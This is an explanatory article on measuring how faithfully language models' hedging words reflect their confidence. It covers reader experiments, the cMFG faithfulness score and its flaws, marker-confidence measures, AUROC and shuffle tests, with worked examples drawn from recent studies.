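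Two further results from these games bear on whether people treat a chatbot as a speaker or a procedure. Opening an answer with "I'm happy to help!" raised reliance by almost 3%, as it might with a person. But players also relied on hedged answers about mathematics twice as often as on hedged answers about law (14.6% against 7.3%), as if they assumed that machines are good at mathematics. People may well treat a chatbot in both ways, depending on the subject.

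### The same grade of hedge in seven languages

Translating the hedges is not enough to repeat any of these experiments in another language. Terranova and colleagues asked GPT-5 mini to write answers at set grades of confidence in English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Mandarin and Hindi. They gave 80 answers per language, spread evenly over four grades, to between seven and ten native speakers. The readers used two sliders to mark the lowest and highest chance of being right that the model seemed to give its answer. The answers named only a letter, as in "I can say with certainty that it's b", so readers were rating the hedge or booster with almost no content around it.

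On average, the ranges spanned 22 points out of 100 in Italian, 23 in English and 29 in Hindi, so any table that assigns a single number to "probably" leaves out a wide range. Italian and Hindi speakers also read the weakest grade as more confident than speakers of the other five languages did, and Japanese speakers read the strongest grade as less confident than everyone else did.

Some of this difference may be cultural, but the Italian phrases for very low confidence may also have been stronger than the English ones. GPT-5 mini wrote each language's answers separately, so "the same grade" means only that the prompt asked for the same grade. The researchers didn't have native speakers check the phrases in all seven languages before the ratings began. The cause matters little to users, because when a model picks its own phrases in Italian, Italian readers will get the same impression from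 them either way.

For 11% of the phrases overall and 25% of the Japanese ones, readers split into groups whose ranges did not overlap. In English and Italian, usually only one person differed from the rest. In eight of the 20 Japanese splits, the smaller group had at least two people, and several of those phrases combined two hedges. One means roughly "I can't assert it, but it may be a". Some readers apparently took the second hedge as adding to the doubt and put the chance near zero, while others took it as cautious support for the answer. Averaging their estimates would not represent either group's reading.

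The dataset can save some work for people who can't recruit readers. Terranova and colleagues built a lookup that rates a phrase by combining the ratings of the most similar phrases in the dataset. For phrases outside the dataset, its estimates of average confidence were off by a mean of 7.5 points. The lookup is accurate enough to sort hedges into strong and weak, but it can't predict how readers will interpret a phrase that comes with an exact date or a named source.

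### General disclaimers

Evidence on blanket warnings is much weaker. *The Transparency Trap* reports an August 2026 survey in which 52 people rated short paragraphs of advice that had no disclaimer, a small or bold disclaimer at the end, or a banner at the top. Trust averaged 3.94 out of 5, and where the disclaimer appeared made no significant difference to how much people said it had influenced them.

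That last question can't have measured what it was meant to, because people who had seen no disclaimer rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of 5, barely below the 3.26 for the banner. The evidence that some people take a disclaimer as a sign of honesty comes from written comments, with one respondent as the example, so the survey shows that the reaction exists but not how common it is.

Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment, reported in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, that compared a generic disclaimer with fuller information. They assigned 500 people to five groups. One group saw only the disclaimer. The other four first read cards about the risks of language models. These cards were either general or specific to health, with or without an explanation of how the risks arise. Everyone then went through the same five ready-made health conversations with a chatbot.

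The cards lowered trust in AI for health information by 0.45 standard deviations, and the health-specific cards lowered it further. Overall, the cards did not make people more confident about deciding when to rely on a chatbot. Compared with the generic disclaimer, they raised that confidence among people who had done well on a short quiz about AI and lowered it among people who don't much enjoy analytical thinking.

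Lower trust isn't necessarily an improvement, and the experiment didn't test whether people got better at telling good answers from bad ones. Every group also saw a disclaimer, so the results can't show whether "AI can make mistakes" works better than no disclaimer.

### How to run a reader test

Anyone who wants to know how readers interpret answers from their own model can combine the better parts of these designs. The core is a grid that pairs each strength of hedge with each level of detail. For a question about a bridge, the six versions might look like this.

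| Hedge | Year only | Exact day and a source |
|---|---|---|
| None | The bridge opened in 1961. | The bridge opened on 14 May 1961, according to the county archive. |
| Mild | The bridge probably opened in 1961. | The bridge probably opened on 14 May 1961, according to the county archive. |
| Strong | I'm not sure, but the bridge may have opened in 1961. | I'm not sure, but the bridge may have opened on 14 May 1961, according to the county archive. |

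Every version should ask readers to rate the same claim, here that the bridge opened in 1961. An exact day is less likely to be right than a year, so a reader may have good reason to rate "14 May 1961" lower. Asking only about the year removes this problem. The right-hand column also cites a source, and readers have good reason to give an archive some weight. A third column with the exact day and no source would separate the effect of precision from that of the citation. Length matters too, given what Steyvers and colleagues found, so the shorter versions need a neutral sentence or two to match the longer ones in word count.

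The share of right answers has to be the same in every cell of the grid. The simplest way to do this is to prepare a right year and a wrong year for each question and use both equally often in every cell. Then neither the hedge nor the detail is correlated with whether the year is right, and any difference in reliance between cells must come from the presentation. But Marvin's players worked out the code within about 20 rounds, and players here would eventually work out that there is none, so it is best to hold back all feedback until the end. It is also best to choose obscure questions so that people can't rely on what they already know.

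A scoring rule like Marvin's works well for measuring reliance if the penalty for wrong answers is larger. If a wrong answer loses *k* points, relying on an answer gains points on average when its chance of being right is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). Marvin's rule uses *k* = 1, which puts the threshold at 50%. Setting *k* = 3 raises that threshold to 75%, which is closer to the point where a mild hedge ought to change someone's decision. Payment should depend on the score. It also helps if looking things up takes real time, as it always does outside the laboratory.

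Ratings are still worth collecting, but only after readers have made their choice, so that the ratings don't influence it. Terranova and colleagues asked how sure the model seemed, whereas Steyvers and colleagues asked how likely the answer was to be right. These questions are easy to confuse, but a reader may notice the model's doubt and still believe the date it gives. A study can detect this only by asking both.

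Each person should see each question once, in a randomly chosen version, and should see enough questions to cover every cell of the grid several times. People differ a lot in how they use sliders and how much they trust AI, so comparisons within one person are far more sensitive than comparisons between groups. Before their experiment, Wu and colleagues estimated from simulations that they would need about 300 people for an 80% chance of detecting effects of the size they expected. Smaller effects would need more people. Testing a product that serves several languages requires native readers of each one. Some training methods use a language model as a simulated reader, but researchers should first check its ratings against people's ratings on the same grid.

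The first comparison should be among wrong answers that carry a strong hedge, between those that give the exact day and the source and those that don't. If people rely on both kinds about equally rarely, the hedge is working. If they rely more on the detailed answers, the detail outweighs the hedge, and the developer can either remove the detail or strengthen the hedge and run the test again. The same comparison among right answers shows how many good answers people disregarded because of the hedge.

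## Scoring an answer for agreement between wording and belief

A reader test measures how much people believe an answer, but not whether the model's own confidence justifies that belief. It is also too slow to run on every answer a model gives. The faithfulness score that Yona and colleagues published in 2024 is faster because a language model reads the answers instead of people. Most later studies of faithfulness use some version of this score.

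### From one answer to a score

Suppose a user asks when a bridge opened and who designed it, and a chatbot replies, "The bridge opened in 1961, and the architect was almost certainly Anna Berg." The scoring procedure has five steps.

1. Split the answer into assertions. This one has two, the year and the architect.
2. Score the decisiveness of each assertion. A second language model, which researchers call a judge, rates the wording. The flat statement of the year might get 1.0, and "almost certainly" might get 0.9.
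3. Put the same question to the chatbot 20 more times and extract the assertions from each new answer.
4. Count the contradictions. If two of the 20 answers give another year and 12 name another architect, the intrinsic confidence is 0.9 for the year and 0.4 for the architect.
5. Subtract the average gap from one. The gaps between decisiveness and intrinsic confidence are 0.1 and 0.5, which average 0.3, so the answer scores 0.7.

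For *n* assertions, each with decisiveness *d* and intrinsic confidence *c*, the formula is:

faithfulness = 1 − (1/*n*) × Σ |*d* − *c*|

The gaps for individual claims are more useful than the overall score for repairing a model. Most of the loss here comes from the claim about the architect, and replacing "almost certainly" with a hedge that conveys 0.4 confidence would raise the score to 0.95. In a long answer, the average can hide a serious mismatch. If an answer states ten facts without hedging, and the model's confidence is 1 in nine of them and 0.2 in the other, the answer still scores 0.92.

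The formula also ignores the direction of each gap, so a model that hedges too much can get the same score as one that hedges too little. The models in the 2024 study sounded too sure, but Gani and colleagues found that the wording of models that reason at length more often understated their confidence, on two of the three measures of confidence used.

Step 4 counts only contradictions, so "Honolulu, Hawaii" and "Hawaii" agree. Some other methods group two answers together only if each implies the other, so they would separate these two. Yona and colleagues thought that too strict, because models often add detail nobody asked for.

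Their rule is too lenient about exact details. Suppose the model first answers "14 May 1961" and then answers only "1961" in all 20 repeats. None of the repeats contradicts the full date, so the exact day gets an intrinsic confidence of 1 even though the model never gave it again. To avoid this, a checker can treat the day as a separate assertion and ask for it directly in the repeated questions.

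Studies also disagree about how to score refusals such as "I don't know". Yona and colleagues left them out, which removed about 1% of answers with an ordinary prompt and 10% with a prompt that asked for hedging. Gani and colleagues instructed their judge to give refusals the maximum decisiveness. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) told human raters to give refusals a zero. A cautious model could score very differently under these three rules, so a published score should come with the refusal rate and the rule for handling refusals.

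### Averaging by level of confidence

Averaging over all of a model's answers gives too high a score to a model whose intrinsic confidence is usually high. Suppose a model never hedges, and gives 90 answers with an intrinsic confidence of 0.95 and 10 with a confidence of 0.05. Its decisiveness is always 1, so each answer's score equals its confidence, and the plain average is 0.86. Averaging within each confidence level first gives 0.95 and 0.05, and the mean of those is 0.5.

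Yona and colleagues call their full metric conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG). They sort answers into ten bands of intrinsic confidence, average the faithfulness scores within each band, and then average those band scores with equal weight. The result estimates how faithful the model would be if every level of confidence from 0 to 1 were equally common.

Equal weighting makes cMFG fragile when a model is rarely unsure. A few answers in the lowest band can determine a tenth of the score, and some bands may be empty. Gani and colleagues point out that if the calculation fills empty bands with a default value, a perfectly faithful model whose confidence is always between 0.6 and 1 can score well below 1.

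They use a variant called cMFG\*, as do Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*. cMFG\* sorts the answers by confidence, divides them into groups of equal size, and weights each group by how much of the confidence scale it covers. It leaves out any part of the scale below the model's lowest confidence or above its highest.

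This fixes the empty bands, but a model that never hedges no longer gets a fixed score. If its confidence is spread evenly between 0.6 and 1, it scores about 0.8 on cMFG\*. On competition mathematics, the small 2024 model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had an average decisiveness of 0.97 and an average confidence of 0.94, and scored 0.91, mostly because its confidence and decisiveness were both nearly always high. Scores on cMFG and cMFG\* are therefore not comparable, and even two cMFG\* scores are hard to compare if the models' confidence covers different ranges.

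Both versions of the score also fail to reward a model for giving a less specific answer when it is unsure. If a model gives only the year because it is unsure of the day, that answer moves from a low confidence band to a high one. But the bands count equally however many answers they hold, so the score may not change. Yona and colleagues tried a prompt that asked for coarser answers when the model was unsure, and the scores stayed between 0.51 and 0.54. That result is weak evidence about whether the prompt helped. The plain average is a better measure of this kind of change.

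### What the published scores mean

The 2024 study used two sets of factual questions: PopQA, which covers obscure people and works, and Natural Questions, which contains real user queries. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three Gemini models had cMFG scores between 0.52 and 0.57. Asking for hedges raised Gemini Ultra's score to 0.70 on PopQA but only to 0.59 on Natural Questions. GPT-4 scored 0.63 on PopQA when the prompt included examples of good hedging. Every other score was below 0.6.

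In May 2026, Yona and colleagues put the leading models of the time at about 0.5 to 0.7, without naming the models or the tests. The newest scores for individual models are from June 2026, when Liu and colleagues used cMFG\* on ten datasets and found averages of 0.70 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.66 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.61 for GPT-5. All three had a prompt designed to make them report their uncertainty faithfully, and ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. Newer models have since replaced them.

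A model can have a cMFG well above 0.5 even when its decisiveness has nothing to do with its confidence. Suppose a model gives one short claim per answer and words every claim as a coin toss, with a decisiveness of 0.5, so its hedges contain no information about its confidence. The gap between decisiveness and confidence is 0 when its confidence is 0.5 and rises to 0.5 when its confidence is 0 or 1. The gaps average 0.25, so its cMFG is 0.75. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) gives the usual reading of these numbers, in which 0.5 means that decisiveness is unrelated to confidence. That reading is correct for a model that always sounds certain, but not in general.

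Random wording also scores well. If decisiveness is spread evenly between 0 and 1, independently of confidence, the average gap is a third and the score is 0.67. Yona and colleagues give 0.5 for random decisiveness, which is right only if the model picks either 0 or 1 at random.

So a rise from 0.5 to 0.7 might mean that a model hedges in the right places, or only that it has become vaguer everywhere. Results from Gani and colleagues suggest that this ambiguity is a real problem. When they estimated confidence by sampling, their two main models averaged 0.66 and 0.67 on cMFG\*, but the rank correlation between decisiveness and confidence averaged only 0.10 across whole reasoning traces. A rank correlation is 0 for unrelated quantities and 1 when their orders match perfectly.

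Anyone reporting a cMFG score should therefore also calculate what the same answers would have scored if they had all been worded at the best single level of decisiveness. For short answers, that score is at least 0.75 if the model's confidence is spread evenly over its range. None of the three commercial models reached 0.75 on average, but the small models that Liu and colleagues trained for faithfulness exceeded it.

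### Scoring the decisiveness

Yona and colleagues used Gemini Ultra to judge both decisiveness and contradictions. To check its judgments of contradictions, they labelled 100 examples themselves, and the resulting confidence scores correlated at 0.97 with the judge's. To check its decisiveness scores, they rewrote 100 answers to include phrases such as "highly likely" and compared the judge's scores with a survey of how people read those phrases. The two broadly agreed, but the survey covered only 18 phrases.

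Tao and colleagues argue that so few phrases can't represent the ways people and models hedge. They had four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, write sentences at five levels of confidence, then paid people to rate 10,000 of the sentences from 0 to 100. They trained DistilRoBERTa, a language model small enough to run on an ordinary computer, to predict the ratings. The table compares its typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) with that of GPT-5 used as a judge. Cost and time are for one pass over SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions.

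| Scorer | Typical error, out of 100 | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with the prompt from Yona and colleagues | 17 | $3.12 | 638 seconds |
| GPT-5 with a direct prompt for a score | 14 | $0.53 | 678 seconds |
| Small scorer trained on the intended grades | 9 | near zero | 1.3 seconds |
| Small scorer trained on human ratings | 7 | near zero | 1.3 seconds |

The small scorer's speed and low cost are a real advantage, especially for training runs that need millions of scores. Its accuracy is less certain because the test favored it. Its human-rated training sentences came from the same pool as the test sentences, with the same questions, models and raters.

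Tao and colleagues also discarded any rating too far from the average for the grade that the sentence was meant to express, which left 12,762 of the 50,000. Some of the discarded ratings came from careless raters, but others may have come from people who read a hedge differently. The remaining test set had 988 sentences of moderate confidence and only 64 of high confidence, so it provides little evidence about boosters. A team with its own style of answer should have people rate a few hundred of its sentences before trusting either kind of scorer.

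A check on a judge is valid only for the exact set-up that was checked, because a judge's accuracy can also vary with the length of the answers and the number scored per prompt. Gani and colleagues found a correlation of 0.88 between Gemini 2.5 Flash and human ratings for short hedged answers, but only 0.63 for longer texts. The number of texts per prompt made an even bigger difference for the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whose correlation on the short answers was 0.44 when it scored one text at a time and 0.83 when it scored 20 in a single prompt.

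The judge's instructions also need checking. One worked example in the prompt that Gani and colleagues used begins "There's little chance that anyone other than", then names a writer as the director of a film. The sentence means that the writer almost certainly directed it, but the prompt gives it a decisiveness of 0.129, close to the usual value for "little chance". A judge that follows this example will score the phrase rather than the meaning of the whole sentence.

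A score based on the average reader's interpretation can hide disagreement among readers. Tao and colleagues say that 30% and 70% are both reasonable readings of "I believe the answer is apple". Suppose half of the readers take it to mean 0.3, the other half take it to mean 0.7, and the model's confidence is 0.5. The average reading is also 0.5, so the hedge gets a perfect score of 1, even though every reader is off by 0.2. Averaging each reader's gap instead gives a score of 0.8. "About even" would score higher on this measure if nearly everyone reads it as 0.5.

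The average gap across readers is never smaller than the gap from their average, so using a single number for each hedge either improves the model's score or leaves it unchanged. A single number may be acceptable for comparing two versions of a model that use similar phrases, but it is a poor way to choose which hedges to teach, because it can't distinguish a phrase that readers agree on from one they interpret differently. The distributions of readers' interpretations are hard to obtain. Tao and colleagues cite earlier work that estimated them for 16 hedges, and regard doing so for free-form wording as an open problem.

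### How many answers to sample

Twenty samples give only a rough estimate of confidence. If a model would agree with its first answer half the time in the long run, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20), or about 0.11, so an estimate anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7 would be unsurprising. The standard error is 0.16 with ten samples and 0.05 with a hundred. It is smaller for answers that the model almost always or almost never repeats.

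This noise also lowers the score, because the formula counts an error in either direction as a gap. By a rough calculation, a model whose wording matches its true confidence exactly, with answers at every level of confidence, would score only about 0.90 with ten samples per question and 0.93 with twenty. Drawing more samples for each question reduces this penalty, but asking more questions doesn't. A fair comparison between two models therefore needs the same number of samples per question for each.

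Liu and colleagues used 32 samples during training, after finding that 16 gave less stable estimates of confidence and a worse final model. Twenty samples are probably enough to compare models over a thousand questions. A hundred would be safer for deciding whether a single answer is at fault, and generating that many still takes little compute if the answer is short.

The sampling temperature also matters because it controls how much chance enters the choice of each word. At zero, a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so it would appear certain of everything. Gani and colleagues sampled at 0.8, while Liu and colleagues mostly used 1.0. It makes sense to use the same setting the model's users get.

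Models that reason at length need a different method, because each new attempt may take different steps, leaving no matching steps to compare. Gani and colleagues kept the reasoning up to a given step, had the model continue from there ten times, and counted how many continuations agreed with the original step. They did this for up to 20 steps in each trace. This method can overstate the model's confidence in a step that follows naturally from a bad guess, because every continuation builds on the same earlier steps.

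The method of estimating confidence can affect scores more than the choice of model. A small distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 averaged 0.66 on cMFG\* when Gani and colleagues estimated its confidence by sampling, and 0.78 when they used word probabilities. Liu and colleagues found a gap of only 0.09 between GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### What repeated answers and hedge words leave out

Repeated sampling measures how stable an answer is. A stable answer can be false, as the entrenched errors in Chauhan's study were, and it is debatable whether stability amounts to belief. Yona and colleagues (2026) cite growing evidence that the training which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant concentrates its answers on a few options and makes it more overconfident. If training taught a model to give the same answer every time it was asked a question, its unhedged statements would become perfectly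 faithful by this measure without being any better grounded. A team that sees faithfulness rise after training should check whether the wording changed or the answers became more uniform.

Answers can also vary for reasons other than ignorance. A model asked when the first Harry Potter film came out might give the date of the premiere in one answer and the general release in another, even though it knows both. The procedure would count these as contradictions and treat the model as if it should have hedged, when a better answer would explain which date is which. Yona and colleagues tried to avoid this problem in 2024 by selecting questions with a single right answer. Ordinary users don't filter their questions this way, so a checker should read a sample of the contradictions before concluding that the model was overconfident.

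Exact dates and named sources can also make an answer sound more decisive, but the 2024 study scored only explicit hedges and ignored even implied doubt, such as "either 1961 or 1962". When the researchers checked their judges on short answers, they varied the hedge but not the amount of detail.

A judge might therefore give 0.7 both to "It probably opened in 1961" and to "It probably opened on 14 May 1961, according to the county archive". Suppose that the day and the archive raise readers' belief in the year to 0.85, while the model's confidence in the year is 0.4. The gap between readers' belief and the model's confidence is 0.45, but the judge's score implies a gap of 0.3. This error is largest when detail makes readers more confident despite a hedge, and these are the answers a checker most wants to find. A reader test that varies hedge and detail separately would reveal the error. If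 readers' belief rises with the detail and the judge's score doesn't, the readers' ratings can be used to train a small scorer like the one Tao and colleagues built.

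## Testing whether the hedges carry information

Faithfulness scores such as cMFG are based on how an average reader would interpret a hedge. But a model might use "perhaps" differently, for example for claims it repeats nearly every time it is asked. If it did so consistently, a reader who knew this could still use the word to gauge the model's confidence. A checker can therefore test whether a hedge carries information by ignoring its usual meaning and looking at which answers it appears in.

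### How often a model is right when it hedges

Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, define marker confidence as how often a model's answers are correct when they contain a given epistemic marker. This measure doesn't require anyone to judge how sure the marker sounds. If a model writes "fairly certain" in 200 answers to questions from one dataset and 150 of them are right, the marker confidence is 0.75.

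They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and five smaller downloadable models, all from 2024, on seven datasets that ranged from school mathematics to law. The prompt told the models to include one marker in each answer. The researchers measured each marker's accuracy on one part of a dataset and used it to predict accuracy on the rest. The average calibration error was 8 percentage points, but it rose to 18 when they applied the same figures to a different dataset. The percentages the models gave when asked for a number had a similar error, 17 points.

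The 8 points are weaker evidence of meaningful hedging than they seem, because a hedge that carries no information would also do well on this test. Suppose a model adds "perhaps" to every fifth answer, whatever the question. On a dataset where the model is right 70% of the time, its "perhaps" answers will be right about 70% of the time in both parts, so the prediction will be nearly perfect. On a harder dataset where the model is right 40% of the time, the accuracy of its "perhaps" answers will fall to about 40% too. The real markers behaved somewhat like this, since the correlation between a marker's accuracy and the model's overall accuracy on each dataset averaged 0.76.

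A hedge that shifts with difficulty could still be useful if it meant "less sure than usual for this kind of question". Markers should then keep the same order from strongest to weakest across datasets, but the average rank correlation between datasets was only 0.21. Even within mathematics, the correlation between a set of school problems and a set of harder ones was only 0.38 for one model and 0.26 for another.

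Some of this disorder could be noise, since the analysis included markers with as few as ten uses. Liu, Zong and colleagues estimate that a marker's accuracy is uncertain by about 23 points with ten uses, 10 points with 50 and 5 points with 200. But when they kept only markers with at least 100 uses, the average rank correlation was still 0.21.

### How sure a model is when it hedges

A model could use "probably" consistently for claims it holds with moderate confidence and still be wrong about most of them. Marker confidence would make that hedge look bad, although it reports the model's state correctly. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, by Liu and Cohan (May 2026), therefore replaces accuracy with intrinsic confidence. The marker internal confidence (MIC) of a marker *E*, for one model on one dataset, is:

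MIC(*E*) = (1/*S*) × Σ conf(*s*)

The sum covers the *S* sentences that contain the marker, and conf(*s*) is the model's intrinsic confidence in sentence *s*, estimated from 20 further answers. If three sentences with "perhaps" have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the MIC of "perhaps" is 0.7.

Liu and Cohan calculated MICs for 13 models on 11 datasets. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-32B, which newer models have since overtaken. Using a marker's MIC to predict the confidence of a new sentence gave an average error of 0.08 to 0.16 within a task and 0.12 to 0.29 across tasks, depending on the model. The table shows some of the MICs for Qwen3-32B. SimpleQA and PopQA contain hard factual questions, HaluEval asks whether a given text contains an invented claim, and SciQ contains school science questions.

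| Hedge | SimpleQA | PopQA | HaluEval | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| probably | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| likely | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| might | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| possibly | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.86 |

The model's confidence was much higher for a science answer with "possibly" than for a SimpleQA answer with "probably", so a reader who had learned how it uses these words on one task would misread them on the other. On SimpleQA, confidence differed by only 0.08 between the two hedges, while individual sentences with "probably" had a standard deviation of 0.16. A single "probably" there conveys very little that "possibly" would not. HaluEval is the exception, with a gap of 0.43 between the two hedges.

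To measure the spread of MICs within a dataset, Liu and Cohan divided their standard deviation by their mean. This ratio averaged 0.08 for Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro and reached 0.29 for Llama 3.1 8B. With a mean MIC of 0.8, a ratio of 0.2 would put most markers between about 0.64 and 0.96. The models had more uncertainty than that to express, since their confidence in individual answers generally ranged from 0 to 1.

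### Why the ranking of markers looks stable

Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as a marker. When they left out unhedged sentences, the ranking of markers became less consistent across tasks for 11 of the 13 models, all except Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.3 70B. The rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, from 0.83 to 0.33 for GPT-5, and to 0.03 for Gemini 3 Flash.

A single category can have this effect. Suppose a model uses four hedges whose order is random on every dataset, but its unhedged sentences always rank highest. The rank correlation for the four hedges alone averages 0. Including the unhedged sentences raises the average to 0.5, although the order of the hedges is still random. With only two hedges, the average would be 0.75. A drop as large as the one for Qwen3-32B therefore suggests that many pairs of datasets had only a few hedges in common.

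For most of these models, the presence of a hedge is a more dependable sign of the model's confidence than the choice of hedge, but even its presence can mislead. On SciQ, GPT-5's average confidence was 0.74 in unhedged sentences and 0.81 in those with "most likely".

Graded hedges are possible, however. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) describes a system, tested with a Qwen and a Llama model, that presents what the model itself knows as a separate "as far as I know" claim. With both models, accuracy fell as the wording became less certain. But the Qwen version used no hedge word in 67% of its answers.

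### How well a hedge marks a wrong answer

Both marker studies told the models to express uncertainty. *Wrong with Confidence*, by Sadi and colleagues, examined unprompted hedges, which are the ones most users see. The five downloadable models it tested in May 2026 left 75.3% of their wrong answers unhedged, with rates ranging from 61% for Gemma 4 31B to 83% for Nemotron 3 Super. The system prompt asked for accurate and concise answers, and the request to be concise may have removed some hedges.

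Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% against 40.2%), but hedges were rare. The published rates imply that the models hedged on about 200 of the 1,169 questions they tried to answer, and got 128 of those wrong. Discarding every hedged answer would lower the error rate only from 44% to 40%, and would lose 72 right answers.

The AUROC takes this rarity into account, because a wrong answer and a right one with equally strong hedges count as only half a success. When a hedge is simply present or absent, the calculation reduces to:

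AUROC = 0.5 + (share of wrong answers hedged − share of right answers hedged) / 2

Sadi and colleagues found hedges on 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones, for which the formula gives 0.57. Their published figure of 0.56 also accounts for boosters. Even if the models had never hedged a right answer, the formula would give only 0.62, so most of the problem was that the models left wrong answers unhedged.

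### Reported confidence as a lossy channel

A hedge can be uninformative because the model has no useful signal of its own uncertainty, or because it has one but its words don't reflect it. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the second problem in 30 downloadable models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They asked each model to rate its confidence from 0 to 10. On eight tasks with fixed answer options, they compared the rating with the probability the model assigned to the option it chose. On two free-text tasks, they compared it with how much the model's answers to the same question varied in meaning.

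On the tasks with fixed options, the two measures' averages for each combination of model, task and prompt had a correlation of 0.48. For individual answers, the correlation averaged only 0.135. A user deciding whether to trust a particular answer needs the measures to agree on individual answers.

Zhang and colleagues describe reported confidence as a lossy channel. If a model has internal confidences of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.95 in three answers but rates them all 9, readers can't recover the order from the ratings. Models that used a wider range of ratings tended to show a higher correlation, but their ratings were also further from the internal probabilities on average. A model that picked its ratings at random would also use a wide range, but its ratings would carry no information about its confidence.

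The weak correlation is partly due to the internal probabilities, not only to how the models report their uncertainty. In the models trained as assistants, these probabilities often bunched near 1, which left little variation for the ratings to reflect. They are also an imperfect measure of what a model is unsure of.

Changing the prompt mostly changed how confident the models sounded. Criticism, praise and irrelevant text at the start of the prompt all raised the models' confidence ratings and made the ratings match their internal probabilities less closely. Telling the models to base their ratings on those probabilities made no significant difference.

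Hedges can carry useful information even if they lose some detail about a model's uncertainty. In a small side experiment, Zhang and colleagues drew 16 answers to each question from GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model from 2025. Choosing the most common answer was right 73.1% of the time. Weighting each answer by one of three verbal grades, such as "moderately confident", raised accuracy to 75.3%, and weighting by a rating from 0 to 10 instead raised it to 78.3%.

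There is also evidence that hedges are more informative before the final answer. In *SELFDOUBT*, Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026) counted hedges in the reasoning, or summaries of it, of seven models answering multiple-choice questions, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and gpt-oss-120b. About a quarter of the reasoning texts had no hedges, and 96.1% of those led to a right answer, compared with about 80% overall. Dividing the number of hedges by one plus the number of phrases such as "let me check" gave a score with an average AUROC of 0.75.

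Part of that may reflect easy questions needing less reasoning, since text length alone reached 0.70. The test also failed for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which produced only seven texts without a hedge, four of which led to right answers. Still, the result suggests that some models include useful hedges in their reasoning but omit them from the answer.

### Preparing the answers for a check

The checks below need a few hundred questions with known answers, the model's reply to each, an estimate of its intrinsic confidence from repeated sampling, and a reliable way to find the hedges. Keyword lists are risky. In an example from *When Certainty Is an Artifact* (2026), a keyword list classed a rambling interview sentence beginning "I think for everyone" as emphatic, because the list included "everyone" as a sign of certainty but didn't include "I think" as a hedge.

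Models also differ in the phrases they use most, so Pandey and colleagues built a separate list for each model from 90 of its reasoning texts. Liu and Cohan instead used a language model to extract the hedges. When they checked 300 of its results by hand, it had missed no hedges, and 97% of the phrases it extracted were correct.

Human raters also need a written definition of hedging. The two raters in *Wrong with Confidence* at first agreed only moderately on which answers were hedged (a kappa of 0.50, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). They agreed completely after rereading the definitions and scoring the answers again.

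### Comparing with a constant rate of hedging

The simplest decorative hedger adds a hedge to a fixed share of its answers, whether they are right or wrong, so its AUROC is 0.5. Comparing a real model with this one before and after training guards against the common mistake of counting only how many wrong answers now have a hedge. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Model | Wrong answers hedged | Right answers hedged | AUROC |
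|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25% | 11% | 0.57 |
| After training, more hedges everywhere | 60% | 46% | 0.57 |
| After training, hedges better placed | 60% | 14% | 0.73 |

Both trained models hedge 60% of their wrong answers, but only the last one has become better at using hedges to separate wrong answers from right ones. The comparison should use questions that the model answered both before and after training. Otherwise, a model that has learned to decline hard questions will have a different set of wrong answers, and the two AUROCs won't be comparable.

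The test can measure faithfulness instead of correctness if it compares answers the model repeats reliably with answers it doesn't, rather than right answers with wrong ones. A hedge can pass one version and fail the other, since a model may reliably repeat a false answer.

For hedges of several strengths, the AUROC comes from ranks. *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026) gives the standard formula. Rank all the answers from least to most hedged, with tied answers sharing their average rank, and add up the ranks of the *n* wrong answers to get *R*. If there are *m* right answers, then:

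AUROC = (*R* − *n*(*n* + 1)/2) / (*n* × *m*)

### Shuffling the hedges

A shuffle test moves each hedge the model wrote to a different answer. If the hedges fit their original answers, the faithfulness score should fall. If the score stays the same, the placement of the hedges carried no information. Shuffling the decisiveness scores in a spreadsheet has the same effect as moving the hedges, so no text needs to be rewritten.

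Suppose a model gives four answers with intrinsic confidences of 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3. If the decisiveness of its wording matches each confidence, its faithfulness is 1, and shuffling the decisiveness scores among the answers lowers it to 0.7 on average. A second model with the same confidences words all four answers with a decisiveness of 0.6. Its faithfulness is 0.7, and shuffling changes nothing. That 0.7 comes entirely from hedging every answer to the same middling degree, though it might look respectable in a table of results.

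With real data, a thousand shuffles show how much the score varies by chance. If fewer than 50 of them score as high as the original arrangement, the hedges are probably not placed by chance. The size of the drop in score also matters, because with enough answers, even hedges that carry only a trivial amount of information will pass this test.

The shuffle should stay within one task, because a model that hedges all its history answers and none of its science answers would do badly after a shuffle across both subjects, even if its hedges didn't indicate which history answers to doubt. A second shuffle, among only the hedged answers, tests whether different hedges mean different things. Given the rank correlation of 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, a model could easily pass the full shuffle and fail this one. In that case, a single hedge might serve readers as well as a dozen different ones.

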